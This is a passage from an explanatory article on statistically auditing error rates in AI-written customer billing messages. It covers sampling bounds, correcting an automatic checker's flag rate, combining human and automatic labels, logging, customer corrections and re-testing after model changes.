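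Suppose reviewers check 300 random messages and find no errors. The true rate could still be above zero, and the highest rate reasonably compatible with this result is the *r* for which a clean sample has only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The 95% upper bound is about 9,900 wrong messages in a million. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 messages without an error, or 4,603 at 99% confidence.

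Auditors call this attribute sampling, because each item either has an attribute (here, an error) or doesn't. They choose a tolerable error rate and compare it with the upper bound calculated from the sample. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives the bounds for 300 and 500 items in the table, and the last row applies the same method to a larger sample.

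| Sample | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 0.26% |

The method also works for messages, but the failure rates auditors usually tolerate are too high for them. In PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items can accept that the true rate is below 5%, but one who finds two cannot. A US government guide (HUD, 2011) accepts rates of 5% to 10%. These limits are for failures of internal controls, such as a missing approval signature on a payment that may well have been correct. A wrong message is itself an error, and a 5% rate would mean 5,000 wrong messages in every 100,000.

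A rule that allows no errors will also reject many good systems. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, a sample of 2,995 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. To pass more of these systems, the company has to use a larger sample and allow a few errors in it. It shouldn't keep drawing new samples until one passes, because a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten.

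### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

An automatic checker can screen every message, but its flag rate isn't the error rate. Suppose 500 of 100,000 messages are wrong, and the checker flags 80% of the wrong messages (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of the correct ones (its specificity). It then flags 400 wrong messages and 1,990 correct ones, which gives a flag rate of 2.39% when the error rate is 0.5%.

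| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Good messages | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

The checker flags 2.39% of messages, almost five times the true error rate, and five out of six flags are false alarms. If the company holds back everything the checker flags, 100 wrong messages still go out.

The Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing, recovers the true rate. If *p* is the flag rate, *a* the sensitivity, *b* the specificity and *r* the true error rate, then the flags consist of errors caught and false alarms:

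p = a × r + (1 − b)(1 − r)

Solving for *r* gives

r = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1) = (0.0239 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.5%

The result is exact only because the example gives the true sensitivity and specificity. A company has to estimate both, and when errors are rare, a small mistake in the specificity changes the result greatly.

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected error rate |
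|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.0% | 0.50% |
| 70% | 98.0% | 0.57% |
| 90% | 98.0% | 0.44% |
| 80% | 98.2% | 0.75% |
| 80% | 97.8% | 0.24% |
| 80% | 97.5% | −0.14% |

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the uncertainty. If *n* is the number of messages checked, and engineers measured sensitivity on *m* bad messages and specificity on *k* good ones, the variance is

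Var(r) = [p(1 − p)/n + r² a(1 − a)/m + (1 − r)² b(1 − b)/k] / (a + b − 1)²

With 100 bad messages and 500 good ones, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from uncertainty in the specificity. The 95% interval runs from below zero to about 2.1%. Checking another million live messages would hardly narrow the interval, because the number of live messages affects only the first term.

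Corrected rates can be unreliable when specificity is estimated from few cases, in medicine as well as in LLM evaluation. In a survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 points because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

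*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative results to zero. It calculates intervals by redrawing the data 10,000 times, with a new sensitivity and specificity each time, so that they reflect uncertainty in both. A company that sets negative results to zero should report the whole interval, because "0%" alone could look like proof that every message was right.

When errors are rare, it is often better to estimate their rate directly from human labels. Measuring a 0.5% rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 human labels on random messages. Using this checker instead would take about 124,000 good messages just to measure its specificity precisely enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labels when about half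 of the answers are wrong, and loses it as errors become rare. Even when the checker estimates the error rate poorly, it is still useful for stopping bad messages.

### Combining human and automatic labels

Prediction-powered inference offers a way to use both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of automatic ones, and the resulting intervals are valid however bad the automatic labels are. For an error rate, a later version of the method comes down to

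r = h + λ(F − f)

*h* is the share of the human-labelled sample that people found wrong, *f* is the share of that sample the checker flagged, and *F* is the share of all the other messages it flagged. The weight λ determines how much the checker's flags affect the estimate.

Suppose people label 2,000 random messages and find 14 wrong, or 0.70%. The checker flagged 2.90% of this sample but 2.39% of the other messages, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more suspicious messages. Weighting that difference by λ = 0.17 lowers the estimated error rate to 0.70% + 0.17 × (2.39% − 2.90%), or 0.61%.

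The original method sets λ to 1. For the checker in the example, that would be about four times less efficient than ignoring the checker, because its many false alarms add noise. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data and is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. Here the best λ is about 0.17, which reduces the number of human labels needed by only 13%. If the checker's specificity were 99.9% instead of 98%, the reduction would be about 64%.

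The human labels have to come from a random sample of live messages. Lee and colleagues show that using a set of planted errors biases the estimate, because the set contains a much higher share of errors than live messages do. The Rogan-Gladen formula can be used when the two shares differ, but it assumes that the checker catches planted and real errors equally often.

If employees already review every flagged message, a simpler option is to sample only the messages that passed. The employees find the 400 errors among the flagged messages, so the only unknown is how many remain in the 97,610 that passed. A random sample of 3,000 of these would contain about three errors on average. Finding three would give an upper bound of 0.26%, or about 250 messages, so the company could be fairly confident that the total number of errors was below 650.

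### A published acceptance standard

arc42, which publishes templates and examples for software design, has an example standard for a customer-support assistant that answers questions about billing and accounts. Every week, a test on at least 500 representative questions must find that the retrieved passages support at least 98% of factual claims. Sampled answers must contain no unsupported claims about critical subjects, such as prices, legal terms and customers' obligations.

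A system can pass the 98% rule even if 24% of its answers contain an unsupported claim. Five hundred answers with 12 claims each contain 6,000 claims, of which 120 could be unsupported. If these errors were independent, 21.5% of the answers would contain at least one. Depending on how the errors clustered, the share could range from 2% to 24%.

The rule on critical claims is much stricter, but its strength depends on the size of the weekly review sample, which the standard doesn't specify. If people review 500 answers and find no critical errors, the upper bound on the true rate of critical errors is 0.6%, or about 600 in 100,000. If they review 50, it is 5.8%. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass a review of 500 answers in about 61% of weeks. Six consecutive weeks without a critical error, covering 3,000 answers, would lower the bound to 0.1%, provided that nobody changed the system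 in the meantime.

Nearly every important claim in a bill explanation concerns a price or an obligation, so the standard, taken literally, would allow almost no errors, and the 98% figure would hardly matter. Neither rule covers omissions, and both compare claims with the passages the assistant retrieved, so a letter to Ms Lopez that omitted the instalment could pass.

A billing company could keep the weekly routine and change the limits:

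- Count wrong messages, including those with omissions, as well as wrong claims.
- Set a separate limit for each level of severity.
- Compare the upper bound with the limit, instead of the observed rate.
- Fix the limits and sample sizes before anyone sees the results.

The company can make a different release decision for each group of customers. In the earlier example with three groups, it might let the system explain ordinary bills, where it found one error in a sample of 1,000, and have employees explain bills with estimated readings or mid-month price changes until the system improves. The upper bound on the error rate for ordinary bills is still about 0.5%, so a company with a 0.1% limit would need a larger sample even for those.

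### What to log

When reviewers find a wrong message, they need to reconstruct how it came about. The log for each message should include:

- a snapshot of every record the software fetched, and the queries that failed or returned nothing
- the calculated fields, and the version of the code that produced them
- the version of each tariff, policy document and template
- the full prompt and the exact version and settings of the model
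- every draft, each checker's verdict and version, and any edits by employees
- the text the customer received, with the time and channel

An audit needs saved copies of the message and of the record as it stood when the model wrote the message. With only a link to the live record, if Ms Lopez pays the $35.00 before anyone investigates, the ledger will show nothing overdue, and the false "You have nothing overdue" will look correct. Running the prompt again may produce a different message from the original.

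*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends storing each fact with its unit, period, sign, owner and original wording, along with the model version. It also uses explicit labels for values that are missing, illegible, ambiguous or not applicable.

arc42 requires complete logs only for sampled answers. That is too little for customer bills, because once reviewers find an error in the sample, they need the logs of all the other messages to find out who else received it.

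### Correcting what customers received

Suppose a reviewer finds the reply that told Ms Lopez she had nothing overdue, and the log shows that the software never queried the ledger. The company can search for every other message with the same gap, compare each with the ledger as it stood at the time, and list the customers who had an overdue instalment. A correction to her might be:

> Our last email was wrong. Your September bill is $108.99, not $91.98, and a $35.00 instalment has been overdue since 15 September. Please pay $143.99 to bring your home account up to date. We won't charge you or cancel your payment plan because of our mistake.

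British telephone and broadband companies already follow a similar procedure for the bills themselves. The *Metering and Billing Direction* from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, requires a company to find the root cause of any overcharge it confirms. If the cause affected other customers, the company must correct all their bills too, where practicable. After a major failure, it must tell its independent assessor within five working days and supply a recovery plan within ten more. If it can't identify the customers who lost money, it must give up the gain by donating the sum to charity or adjusting its prices. According to Ofcom's *Metering and billing* (2023), the scheme is compulsory for providers with more than £55 million in relevant yearly turnover.

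The scheme covers charges, not the text that explains them, and its accuracy limits are far too tight for people to confirm by checking a sample. For example, the count of calls and other usage must be accurate to within one in 25,000. Showing that fewer than one message in 25,000 is wrong would take a sample of about 75,000 messages with no errors. Only automatic comparison with the records is practical at that scale, which is another reason to have code write or check the amounts.

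Correcting an error sometimes requires refunds or compensation. Ofgem reported that Octopus Energy had offered both, where due, after an error involving final bills for customers with prepayment meters.

An audit's speed matters as much as its completeness. If the company cancels Ms Lopez's plan on 15 October, an audit that finds the error on 20 October is too late to help her. A weekly sample can show that the system makes such errors, but the most serious ones need to be caught before the message goes out.

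### After a change of model or tariff

A sample with no errors is evidence only about the version of the system that produced it. Ofcom requires companies to analyse the risks before every planned change to a billing system, and the same rule makes sense for software that explains the bill.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New writing model or prompt | The full test set, the changed-field tests, the checker's sensitivity and specificity, and a new live sample |
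| New tariff | Expected answers, calculated fields, templates, and cases that span the date of the change |
| New checker | Planted errors and confirmed good messages, plus a second check of stored messages |
| New database or ledger | Changed-field tests on every required field |

A new writing model can change the checker's accuracy even when the checker stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better one look worse, with apparently high confidence.

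This could easily happen with bills. Suppose a new model lowers the true error rate from 0.5% to 0.2%, but its wordier style reduces the checker's specificity from 98% to 97%. The checker now flags 3.15% of messages. If the Rogan-Gladen formula still uses the old specificity, it gives an error rate of 1.5%, which is three times the old model's true rate, even though the new model makes fewer errors.

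After the tests, the company can first use the new version for a small share of messages, with employees approving each one. That share should include messages to customers whose price changes mid-month, because the change affects their bills immediately.

### The limits of human review

Having an employee approve every message doesn't scale well. At three minutes each, 100,000 messages would take 5,000 hours. Reviewing only the 2,390 flagged messages would take about 120 hours, but the reviewers would never see the 100 wrong messages that the checker passed.

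Most of the flagged messages would be fine, so reviewers would be tempted to approve them without reading closely. If reviewers missed a fifth of the 400 errors in their queue, another 80 wrong messages would go out, for a total of 180. Adding a second reviewer would help less than it would if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, because both are likely to miss the same things.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 606 flags on medical answers and found that 284 were genuine hallucinations and 235 were errors by the checker. Most of the others came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. When the checker flagged the same item in all four versions of the system, the problem was genuine 56% of the time, compared with 26% when it flagged the item in only one, which gave the experts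 a way to set priorities. A billing company could similarly review first the messages that fail several separate checks.

The company can test its reviewers by adding drafts with known errors to their queue and blocking those drafts from going out. The results would also help interpret a figure like Kraken's 89% of drafts sent without revision. If reviewers catch nearly all the planted errors, the drafts they send unrevised are probably good, but if they approve most of the drafts with planted errors, their approval is adding little protection.
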